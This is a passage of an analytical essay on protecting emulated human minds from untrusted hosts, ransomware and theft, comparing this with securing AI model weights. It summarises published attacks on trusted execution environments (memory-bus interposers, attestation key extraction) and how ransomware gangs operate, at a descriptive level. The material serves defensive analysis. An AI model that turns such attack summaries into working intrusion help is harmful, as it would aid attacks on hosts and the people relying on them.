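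One possible check is a digital signature, a number that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose a man's sister signs her letters to his emulation. The host can't forge her signature, even if it can read every neuron in his simulated brain, because his brain never held her secret key. But he would normally check the signature with a program running on the host, and the host could make that program report that any letter was genuine.

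Yang and colleagues exploited this weakness with a fake browser. The browser made a properly encrypted connection to a real bank, but it held the key, so the attacker could read and change whatever passed through it. When the researchers asked for a transfer of $1, the bank received a request for $5, though the confirmation page in the headset still showed $1.

The brother could try to check a signature in his head. For 2,048-bit RSA, a common kind, he would have to multiply two 617-digit numbers and divide the result by a third, 17 times over, which takes about 13 million single-digit steps. At one step every two seconds, this would take ten months without sleep. He would also need paper, which would be part of the host's simulation. A host that could edit his mind directly could alter the public key he remembered, or make him feel certain that the answer had come out right, without waiting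 for him to finish.

A valid signature also does not show that a letter is recent. He could guard against replayed letters by sending his sister a new random number each time and asking her to sign it with her reply. His own signatures would be less safe, because his secret key would be stored on the host or in his head. A host that obtained the key could write to his sister in his name.

The two of them could agree on a secret before the scan, which needs no arithmetic. She might, for example, mention a particular childhood dog whenever it is really her. If the host controls only his senses, it can't easily guess the dog's name. But it could let the real sister mention the dog and then take over the conversation, much as Yang's team let the interviewer ask two questions before switching to recordings.

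If the host can also restart him from a snapshot, it can keep guessing until it gets the secret, which Christiano's counter is meant to prevent. A false sister would need at most 10,000 attempts to guess a four-digit code. The host might also get the secret by watching his brain. López Bernal's 2020 paper describes an experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, who extracted information such as PINs by showing people chosen images and looking for a telltale response in the electrical activity at the scalp. The host could watch every neuron. A host that could alter him could change which name he expected.

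An outside witness can find out things that the emulation can't, because she doesn't depend on its senses. If the sister visited the data centre, she could check the host's clock against her watch, and the letters it had delivered against her own copies. But she would have trouble telling her brother what she found, because her warning would have to reach him through *i* and he would have to recognize her by a signature or a secret. Ten witnesses would have the same problem, because all their messages would go through the same host.

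She could also be talking to the wrong copy. A host could run two copies of her brother, treat one well and let it meet visitors, and mistreat the other. Both would remember her and pass any test she set. Even with only one copy, the host could restore him from a snapshot taken before the mistreatment, and he would honestly tell her that nothing was wrong.

These checks would be far more useful inside something like Christiano's sealed program, where the host could neither read the secret nor alter the part that checks the signature. The host could still hold back messages. If friends promised to send a signed message every day, a missing one would be a warning. But if the host paused the whole program for a year and then delivered the old messages in order, the emulated person would notice no gap. To learn the date, he would have to send out a new random number and have a friend sign it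 along with that day's date. He would then learn that at least a year had passed, but only after the host had started him again.

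## Secret control of the host machine

The emulated brother in the last section could not trust his clock or the program that checked his letters, because both ran on his host's machines. The company named on his contract may control only some of the many layers that make up the host. An intruder, employee or supplier who secretly took over one layer could copy or pause him while the company believed it was treating him well.

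### The layers under an emulation

The top layer is the application, the program that simulates the brain and its surroundings. Its developers have the most usable access because they know which number belongs to which neuron. They could hide a command that saves a snapshot to someone else's storage, and only a person who read the code closely would find it. The operating system underneath loads the program and gives it memory. An administrator at that level can copy the whole running program without understanding it, and the copy will run just as well.

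The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), an ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory, control its devices, pause it, take snapshots of it, and move it to another computer at will. If the first computer kept its copy after such a move, the records would still show one routine transfer.

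Firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer, runs before the machine's other software, so a malicious change there can survive a complete reinstallation of that software. The firmware runs on a processor whose maker chose its design and secret keys. Building staff can attach a device, pull out a drive or cut the power. Suppliers can alter a part before it arrives.

Attackers can also hide well in lower layers. A security program inside the virtual machine can detect only what the hypervisor exposes to it, so it has nothing to record if the hypervisor pauses the machine, copies it and resumes it. The list of computers running an emulation is no better as evidence, because the host writes it.

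### Intruders, suppliers and insiders

In March 2025, Broadcom warned that attackers were already exploiting flaws in its VMware hypervisors, which many company data centres use. Somebody with administrator rights inside one virtual machine could use the flaws to take control of the hypervisor, and from there reach every other virtual machine on the same computer. This access is also why ransomware gangs target hypervisors. Broadcom released patches, but even customers who installed them immediately could already have been attacked. An emulation that shared a computer with strangers' virtual machines would be exposed to attack from any of them.

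The best-known supply-chain case began in 2020, when intruders hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates, including several US government departments, and the back door went undiscovered for about nine months. The intruders then exploited only a small fraction of those customers. An attacker seeking one particular mind could be just as selective, and an attack on few victims is harder to notice.

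Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access at the US National Security Agency, copied classified files for months before he left the country in 2013. Officials said later that year that they might never know everything he had taken. Few companies that host emulations will guard their systems as well as an intelligence agency does.

Cloud companies try to prevent such cases with background checks, audits and limits on who can reach which network. Asad and colleagues point out that these measures are administrative. They make misuse riskier for the employee, but an employee with privileged access can still read the memory.

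### Hardware meant to keep the operator out

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, is supposed to remove that ability by keeping a program's data hidden even from the machine's operator. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. Intel sells a similar system called TDX and an older one called SGX.

In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, so a hypervisor that reads the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip also checks a table of who owns each page of memory, so the hypervisor cannot quietly swap pages or put back old ones.

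The small processor also supports remote attestation, which lets people far away check what is running. When a virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it, using a key derived from a secret burned into the chip at the factory. Anybody can check the signature against AMD's certificates. A person's friends could keep the key to that person's encrypted scan on their own computer and release it only to a machine whose report matched a simulation program they trusted. The host could then store the scan and run the emulation without being able to read either.

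The fingerprint in an attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe, so a version with a back door gets an equally valid signature. Publishing the code would help, since outsiders could inspect it and compute the fingerprint themselves. A report also doesn't show how many copies the host has started. The same program on two machines would pass on both, so the friends would have to keep count and refuse to release the key twice. Whenever the host told them that a machine had crashed and needed the key again, they would have to decide whether the first copy had really stopped.

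The friends might also be connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. If the friends' computer sent a decryption key over such a connection, the attacker would get the key.

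AMD's design does not guarantee that an emulation will keep running. Asad and colleagues note that no one can enforce availability against an adversary who controls the power switch.

### Attacks that need a hand on the machine

Another gap in the design matters more for emulations. The design treats the hypervisor's operator, the cloud company, as a possible attacker, but assumes that whoever physically holds the running computer will not tamper with it. Asad and colleagues note that the same company typically fills both roles.

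*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes spying on a server's memory traffic with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work it cites. The attack used an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot, and also needed control of the core of the operating system. Server chips from Intel and AMD always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled block, so an eavesdropper can learn which block stands for which value without breaking the cipher.

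In this way they extracted the keys that fully updated Intel machines use to attest that they are protected. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that an unprotected computer is protected. They also recovered keys that a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine was using to sign messages. They could also present an attestation from one computer's Nvidia chip as if it came from another.

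The forged reports are the main danger to an emulation. On chips like the H100, the fast memory that would hold the mind's state is in the same package as the processor, so an interposer in a memory slot cannot reach it. But a host with a forged report can get the friends' computer to send the key to an unprotected machine, where the host can read everything.

Chuang's team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all shared one master key. They extracted a key from a single computer and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. An early emulation might run on 20,000 chips, or 2,500 servers with eight chips each. If the servers shared a key in the same way, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that the key would be exposed would be about 92 percent.

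Two other interposers appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted an Intel attestation key with second-hand equipment that also cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven researchers built for under 50 euros, works only with the older DDR4 memory. Its makers wrote on the attack's website that they could turn it malicious later "with just a flip of a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025), so testing a server on arrival would not rule out such a device.

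The DDRop attack, from September 2026, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. It uses a device whose parts cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine only once and does the rest in software. The device discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The old data still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot check their age. The effect is like restoring an emulated person from an old snapshot, but on a smaller scale.

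On Intel's TDX, the team used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and put everything back. The machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. If it had been running an emulated person, the attackers would have had a snapshot that neither the person nor their friends could detect. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, but a stronger mode still lets attackers forge the attestation report of their own virtual machine. The effects on AMD were more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

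Chip makers have mostly declined to treat these attacks as flaws. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication that had already excluded physical attacks, and advised customers to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. In December 2025, AMD did release fixes for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, but maintained that this attack was also outside the design's scope.

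Their position is consistent, and it may be good enough for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but it is much less useful to someone who wants the hardware because they do not trust the host. Software updates will not fix the problem either. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption on current processors.

### Attacks from software alone

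Chip makers accept responsibility for attacks in which a malicious hypervisor gets in without touching the hardware, and researchers keep finding new ones. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a privileged host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had released updates for its main server chips months before the January announcement, so a customer with an honest host had little to fear by then.

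The table that records who owns each page of memory has been a recurring weak point. Three attacks, RMPocalypse in October 2025, Fabricked in April 2026 and Mior in November 2026, corrupted it while the memory protection was starting up. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor set up the system incorrectly, which lets the attacker read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

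Mior has much the same effect as Fabricked but works differently, so the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it worked in all 1,000 attempts, all on one processor. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the firmware and a device such as a graphics card, all of which a host normally has. Skyfall, which became public in the same week, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. An attacker who recovered such a key from an emulation's host could decrypt the stored snapshots whenever they liked.

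AMD listed its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall in August, but it did not plan to send server makers the remaining firmware for Mior until December. The customer then depends on the host to install it. Attestation can help because a report can include the firmware version, so friends can refuse to send a key to an outdated machine. But that check fails if the signing secret has leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 paper, describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their signing keys. The secret is part of the chip, so an update cannot replace it.

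A host may learn something even when the encryption holds. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research in which the host traced which parts of memory an Intel virtual machine used, without reading the contents. An emulation needs less computation if it updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, but its pattern of memory use would then probably follow the pattern of firing neurons. Inferring thoughts from that pattern would be hard, but a host could record it for years. AMD also considers this kind of leak out of scope, and advises developers to write programs whose behaviour does not depend on secret data. An emulation would then have to update every synapse at every step, which would lose much of the saving in computation.

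### Which hosts such hardware can stop

Up-to-date hardware of this kind would stop many of the people who might try to get at an emulation. A stranger who escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine would find only encrypted memory. So would an administrator who had passwords but could not enter the server room, unless they knew of a flaw that AMD or Intel had not yet fixed. Somebody who stole drives from a switched-off server would get only encrypted files. These are large gains for an ordinary emulation company with honest managers, which mainly has to worry about intruders and the occasional dishonest employee.

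Dishonest managers, by contrast, can fit an interposer in their own building, with nobody to catch them, and try again if it fails. They can also wait for researchers to publish new attacks, since the host decides when to replace its chips, and a chip that resists every known attack when they buy it may be vulnerable five years later. A government can order the managers to allow access, as De Meulemeester's team points out. The host needs to succeed only once, because copying a mind can't be undone.

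Some customers of trusted hardware now check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept only processors in known, physically secure locations, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist interposers better. Checking the location keeps out a criminal who runs a server at home, but the customer has to trust the owner of the building.

An emulation could have one company own the building and another run the hypervisor. TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access and control of the software, so the two companies would have to cooperate to carry out either attack. The building's owner could still restart a machine with its own software, but that would interrupt the emulation, and the emulation's friends could withhold the key until they had an explanation. Separating the roles would not protect against a state that can compel both companies.

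Intel's SGX suggests that the owner might do better with a much smaller protected device. The early version on personal computers encrypted data differently on every write, and *TEE Anchor* reports that it resisted this class of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up such protections to encrypt a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. A mind needs the larger amount, but the device in Christiano's scheme holds only a key and a counter, so its makers would not face the same trade-off. This is probably the most promising form of the tamper-resistant hardware that Sandberg wanted. It would still have to withstand attempts to open the chip or disturb its power supply, and a hostile host could keep trying for as long as the person ran on its machine.

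## Ransom attacks on hosts and what they imply for a running mind

An attacker can extort money by stopping a host from running a mind, then selling the means to restart it. Protected processors are little help against this, because they hide data, and an attacker can lock data without reading it. Gangs extort ordinary companies this way every day, so there is plenty of evidence about how the attacks work, which victims pay and what they get for paying.

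### How an attack would unfold

Most attackers start by tricking a person. *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos of 2,158 organisations that had suffered attacks, traces half of the attacks to malicious or phishing emails and another 23 percent to stolen passwords. The intruder works from the first compromised account towards the administrators' accounts, which control many machines at once. The intruder then copies out whatever looks valuable, deletes or locks the backups, and finally encrypts the live data.

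The malware typically locks each file with its own key, then locks that key with the attacker's public key. Only the attacker's private key can undo this, so victims gain little by capturing the malware. Victims pay the ransom to get the private key, or a program that contains it.

A hypervisor treats a virtual machine's disk as a large file, so someone who controls the hypervisor can lock every virtual machine on a computer without logging in to any of them. In February 2023, a campaign called ESXiArgs did this to VMware hypervisors, and American officials counted more than 3,800 compromised servers worldwide. Some victims rebuilt their machines because an early version of the malware had left the largest disk files readable, but the attackers soon changed the malware.

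A running emulation keeps its current state in fast memory, which goes blank when the power fails. An attacker who locked the disks and crashed the machines would therefore destroy the latest state, so that even he could not recover it. A more careful attacker would first pause the emulation, save its state to disk, and lock that file along with every snapshot he could reach. Either attacker would probably also tell the host that he had a copy and threaten to publish it.

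An attacker who claims to have copied an emulation might be bluffing. Copying 8 petabytes over a 10-gigabit line takes two and a half months, but locking the emulation could take seconds. If the host already encrypts its snapshots, the attacker can lock or delete just the keys, which are a few dozen bytes each.

### A pause, lost time, or permanent loss

If the attacker saved the final state and the host gets it back intact, the emulated person resumes mid-thought and feels no interruption, but may have missed a funeral or lost a job. Of the organisations that Sophos surveyed, 55 percent had fully recovered within a week and 83 percent within a month. Delays of that length would be bearable for someone living at normal speed, but Hanson's fast emulations would suffer more. If a person's friends ran a thousand times faster than humans on another host, the person would miss 19 years of their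 lives during a week's outage.

If the final state is gone, the host has to restart the person from the last snapshot, and they wake with no memory of anything since. More frequent snapshots would reduce the loss, but saving an 8-petabyte mind in full at Hanson's five-minute interval would mean writing about 27 terabytes a second. In a ransom attack, the most important snapshot is the one in another building, beyond the attacker's reach, and sending a full one there would take the same two and a half months. Sending only the changes helps. If 1 percent of the state changed each day, the day's changes would take 18 hours to send, but at 2 percent the line would fall behind.

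People disagree about how bad it is for an emulation to lose time when its host restores an old snapshot. One view compares this to surgery under sedatives that leave a patient with no memory of the operation, where nobody thinks the patient died. On this view, someone restored from yesterday's snapshot loses a day. On another view, the person who lived through that day is gone, and the host has started a close replacement. The disagreement hardly matters if only five minutes are lost, but it matters a great deal if the only surviving file is the original scan from ten years ago and the person who wakes has no memory of a spouse they met since.

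If no usable state, snapshot or scan remains, the loss is permanent unless the attacker copied the person before locking everything else. In that case, the stolen copy is the last backup, and recovery would depend on the attacker having kept it safe.

### CloudNordic

On 18 August 2023, attackers shut down every system at CloudNordic, a Danish company that ran servers, websites and email for other firms, and at its sister company AzeroCloud. Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* cites Danish press reports that the attack affected hundreds of companies. CloudNordic was moving servers between data centres at the time, and some of them were already infected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023).

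The attackers reached the administration systems. From there they encrypted the disks of all the virtual machines and both the primary and secondary backup systems, according to the company's statement, translated by LowEndBox. The company wrote that it could not and would not pay, and that most customers had lost everything they stored with it, TechTarget reported. Its director told a radio station that he did not expect to have any customers left.

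CloudNordic also said it had seen no sign that the attackers copied out large amounts of data. This fits the idea that locking a large host's data is easier than stealing it. But it is the victim's own account, written soon after an attack that crashed all its machines, which makes it weak evidence that the attackers took nothing.

The two backup systems gave much less protection than two backups should. If each backup has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000. If one administrator's account can wipe both, the chance of losing both is the chance that an attacker takes over that account. An emulated person could get better protection by paying an unconnected company to hold their snapshots on drives that the first host's staff cannot overwrite. But they would need somebody outside to check that the second company had a working copy, because the first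 host controls what they see.

### How many victims pay

Ransomware gangs are attacking more organisations, while a smaller share of their victims pay. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims listed on the gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). These listings are the gangs' own claims. Another firm, Comparitech, counted 2,627 in the same quarter, of which victims had confirmed only 247, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

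Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely by source. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that just over 20 percent of its cases in one quarter ended in payment. In 2019, 77 percent of its clients paid, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report from its parent company, Veeam. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* quotes a Verizon report that implies 31 percent.

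The lowest figure for how often victims pay comes from decisions that became public. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) counts 244 payments among 1,748 such decisions since 2018, or 14 percent, and puts this year's rate at just under 9 percent. Victims who pay have good reason to keep quiet, so these rates are almost certainly too low for victims as a whole.

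Sophos found that 48 percent of organisations paid when attackers had encrypted their data. This is probably the best guide to how often victims would pay to unlock an emulation, because these attackers had stopped something the victim needed. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), 15 percent of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when a gang stole data but locked nothing.

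Threats to publish stolen data used to work better. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces a series of mass thefts by one gang, Cl0p. Coveware estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in 2021, close to 20 percent in an attack in early 2023, and about 2.5 percent in another a few months later. In 2024 none of Coveware's own clients paid. But the data in these thefts belonged to companies, which can survive embarrassment. The Silent Ransom group, which steals confidential files from law firms, was still collecting very large payments in 2026. Someone threatened with the release of their whole memory would have more in common with the law firms' clients.

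Ransoms are large, but a prosperous family could pay them. Coveware reported a median payment of $400,000 and an average of just over $1 million for the third quarter of 2026, while Sophos found a median of $769,000. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was only $59,565, according to The Record, probably because tracing cryptocurrency also picks up small payments that consultants never hear about.

Companies pay ransoms less often mainly because they can recover without the attacker. In Sophos' survey, 66 percent of organisations with encrypted data used backups to restore them, up from 54 percent a year earlier. A host with poor backups would not benefit from this trend.

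### What the money buys

In Sophos' survey, only 2 percent of organisations whose data was encrypted recovered none of it by any means. But in a 2025 survey that Veeam cites, only 10 percent of organisations that paid recovered more than 90 percent of their data, and most recovered less than half. Both could be right, since Sophos asked whether organisations got data back and the other survey measured how much.

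A company can work without a tenth of its old files, but losing a tenth of a snapshot's data could be fatal for an emulation. The snapshot might lack the state of more than eight billion neurons, and which ones would depend on how the program had arranged them on disk. If the missing data included the brainstem, which keeps people awake, the restored person might never regain consciousness.

The attacker could also return an altered file, either on purpose or because his decryption program is faulty. The host's best check is a fingerprint, a short number that a program computes from the whole file and that changes if anything in the file does. Friends could safely hold the fingerprint of every snapshot, since nobody can rebuild a person from a fingerprint.

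Paying to keep data secret has a much worse record. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they learned that it still had data it had promised to delete. Coveware notes that many professional advisers had recommended paying because LockBit seemed to have a financial reason to keep its word. In June 2026, the software company Klue reportedly paid one group to delete customer records, but a second group turned out to have samples. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. In an interview with the Japanese technology site ASCII, *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), Coveware's James Finlay described a victim who paid eight times.

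Nobody can calculate from these cases how often paying works, because a victim can't tell a gang that quietly keeps the data from one that deletes them. A victim may believe for years that the payment worked. The companies that paid Silent Ransom to keep their breaches secret learned that it hadn't when somebody leaked the gang's chat logs, which identified several of them.

An emulation would be harder to publish than company files. The gang released about 5.8 terabytes after the Berlin state government refused its ransom demand in 2026. An 8-petabyte mind is about 1,400 times larger, and few people could download it, let alone run it. A private sale on hard drives is more plausible, and judging by Klue's case, victims might not hear of it. The attacker could also threaten to mistreat the stolen copy, and paying him would not prove that he had stopped.

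### Attacks on hospitals

Computer failures already kill patients whose treatment depends on computers. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks (results reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, 2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent. If three in every hundred would ordinarily have died, about four did.

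The study's design makes the result fairly convincing. Gangs may pick hospitals that were already badly run, which would make a comparison with other hospitals misleading, so Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with ones that gangs attacked at least five weeks later. Looking only at patients already admitted also helps, because a hospital in trouble may turn away less urgent cases and be left with sicker patients.

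In June 2024, the gang Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result due to the attack was one of several factors that had contributed to a patient's death.

These deaths are only a partial guide to the risks for emulations. Patients die in a ransomware attack because their illnesses continue while the computers are down. A cleanly halted emulation does not get worse, so a pause of three weeks would do it no more physical harm than a pause of three seconds. But it would have no substitute for its computer, whereas a hospital can fall back on paper and telephones. The evidence about the attackers carries over best, since the chance of killing somebody has not deterred them. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health counted 374 attacks on American health care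 providers between 2016 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 43 to 91.

### Who could pay for someone who is switched off

A halted person cannot negotiate, authorize a bank transfer or say whether they want anyone to pay. Their savings may be out of reach if only they knew the password. An executor can act for the dead, but the law would have to decide whether someone is dead when their files still exist but are locked.

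The host is the obvious payer because it usually receives the ransom note. Veeam argues that attackers' leverage grows with the gap between the people who suffer from the stoppage and the people who authorize payment. In a case that fits this argument, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) describes a clinic that told its negotiator it could not go on because people could not be without their health care. The negotiator bargained the attackers down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend, and the clinic was running again by the end of Monday.

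CloudNordic does not fit this pattern, because its customers suffered most of the harm and it refused to pay. A gap between who is harmed and who pays probably helps the attacker only if the payer has to answer for the harm, as a clinic does to its patients. A host whose contract limits its liability to a refund of one month's fees could decide that losing a few emulations would cost less than paying a ransom, and the people it lost could not complain.

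Relatives, an employer or an insurer might pay instead. Any other copy of the same person running elsewhere might also pay, and would at least know what the halted copy would have wanted. The law might forbid a public body from paying. DCOD says that such bans, including North Carolina's, have encouraged victims to refuse openly.

The sensible course is to plan for a ransom demand in advance, much as people appoint someone to make medical decisions for them. The emulated person could name a trustee, give that trustee access to some money, and set the most they may pay. Announcing publicly that nobody will ever pay may not deter an attack. Check Point attributes most gangs' choice of victims to accessibility and opportunity, so an attacker may not read the announcement until he has already locked the host.

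### When paying is worthwhile

A trustee with money still has to decide whether to spend it. Let *p*₀ be the chance of getting the person back without paying, *p*₁ the chance after paying, *V* the value of the person's life, and *R* the ransom. Paying is worthwhile if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *R*

This estimate uses $13 million for *V*, close to the figure American transport regulators use. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

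Suppose a host with good backups has a 0.90 chance of recovery without paying and a 0.95 chance if it pays. The gain from paying is 0.05, so the most worth paying is $650,000. If the backups are poor and the chance without paying is only 0.20, the gain is 0.75 and the limit rises to $9.75 million. The median demand in Sophos' survey was $698,000, slightly above the first limit and far below the second.

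The second limit assumes that attackers usually deliver what they promise. If the more pessimistic survey is right and paying raises the chance only to 0.50, the limit falls to $3.9 million. It should fall further if paying attracts more demands. If each payment has a 50% chance of leading to another demand for the same amount, the expected total is twice the first ransom.

The formula assumes that recovery is all or nothing, but a host may have an intact snapshot that is a month old. Spread evenly over 40 remaining years, $13 million comes to about $27,000 a month, so if losing a month's memories is as bad as losing a month of life, a trustee should pay no more than that for the latest state. If restarting from the snapshot only creates a replacement, the life of the person who lived through that month is still at stake, and with a 0.95 chance of success the limit would be $12.35 million.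 The person therefore has to tell the trustees, before an attack, which view they hold.

An attacker would prefer to ransom many emulations at once. By the same calculation, a host with weak backups that runs a hundred emulations could justify paying up to $975 million for a key that frees them all. Few hosts would have that much money. Sophos found that median demands rise from about $140,000 for the smallest companies to $5.7 million for the largest, which suggests that gangs base their demands on what the victim can afford. Early hosts would look able to pay a lot because of their large data centres and wealthy backers.

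This sum leaves out the threat to publish. Including it would add the amount by which paying reduces the chance of publication, multiplied by the harm publication would do. That harm could be enormous, but the record of LockBit, Klue and MIP suggests that paying reduces the chance only slightly, and by an amount nobody can measure. A trustee could reasonably pay to get a person back but refuse to pay for a promise to delete the copy.

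### Backups against secrecy

Backups weaken an attacker's threat, so ransomware gangs go after them first. But an attacker who steals a snapshot that can restore a person can also run it.

Suppose an attack on the host has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each backup, thieves have a one-in-fifty chance of stealing each one over the years, and all these events are independent. With one backup, the chance of losing it in the attack is 10 percent and the chance of theft is 2 percent. With three, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that thieves get at least one rises to about 6 percent. With five, the chance of losing them all is one in 100,000, and the chance of theft is nearly 10 percent. After the second or third backup, each extra one adds more danger than it removes, unless the owner considers theft far less bad than death.

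Encrypting the backups eases this conflict, because the owner can then spread copies widely and mainly has to protect the key. The key needs a backup too, because losing it is as bad as losing every snapshot. Cryptographers can split a key among five friends so that any three can rebuild it but two learn nothing about it. If each friend has an independent one-in-ten chance of losing their share, and the same chance of letting a thief copy it, then loss and theft of the key are each just under 1 percent likely. The thief would also still have to steal a snapshot. Vastaamo's psychotherapy patients, whose records were stored unencrypted, would have been far better off with this arrangement.

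The friends would still have to give the key to some computer before the person could run again. An intruder may remain in the old host after an attack, and could use the key to steal the mind. A cautious group would wait for clean machines, which would lengthen the pause, though the person wouldn't feel it. Restoring the backup would take time anyway. Sending it over the network would take months, but a van could deliver the drives overnight, and a new host that read them all in parallel could load them in about a day.

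Christiano's tamper-resistant counter sharpens the conflict because it hinders friends restoring a backup as well as thieves running one. Someone protected by it would have much less to fear from theft, but a gang that locked the host and destroyed the signed inputs needed for restoration could demand nearly the full value of that person's life as ransom.

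## How protecting a mind compares with protecting AI model weights

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, have a lot in common with a stored brain scan. They are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. AI laboratories already guard them, and researchers have spent several years studying who might steal them and how to prevent it. Much of that work would apply to a mind, but some of the best defences would harm the person they protect.

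### Who might steal weights, and how

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, information security and AI companies, and searched public records for real attacks. They listed 38 routes an attacker could use to get at the weights. They included a route if they found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret.

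The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. A score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed, and the final figures are rough midpoints of the experts' opinions. RAND's researchers suspect the figures are too low for the strongest attackers, because many of their interviewees with national security experience said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

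Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. The other 33, which include bribing an employee, exploiting out-of-date software and planting a device in the building, would work just as well against a company that stored brain scans. For most of the scores, RAND assumed a victim with only the basic security of an average technology company. That may fit a young scan-storage firm better than a leading AI laboratory. But the study covers only theft and copying, so it is little help in assessing ransom or tampering.

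RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals making a moderate effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Level 3 requires two independent layers of defence, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight.

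In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not the top ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping governments.

Security engineers have since begun to write down what level 5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in enclaves, each inside one building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical device would limit how much data could leave, and processors would run only code that the owner had tested and signed. The engineers want laboratories to be able to switch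 all this on within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

Their document is a first draft, and it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Its acknowledgments include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it draws on inside knowledge but is not an independent assessment of the laboratories. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach that level.

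### What the laboratories say they do

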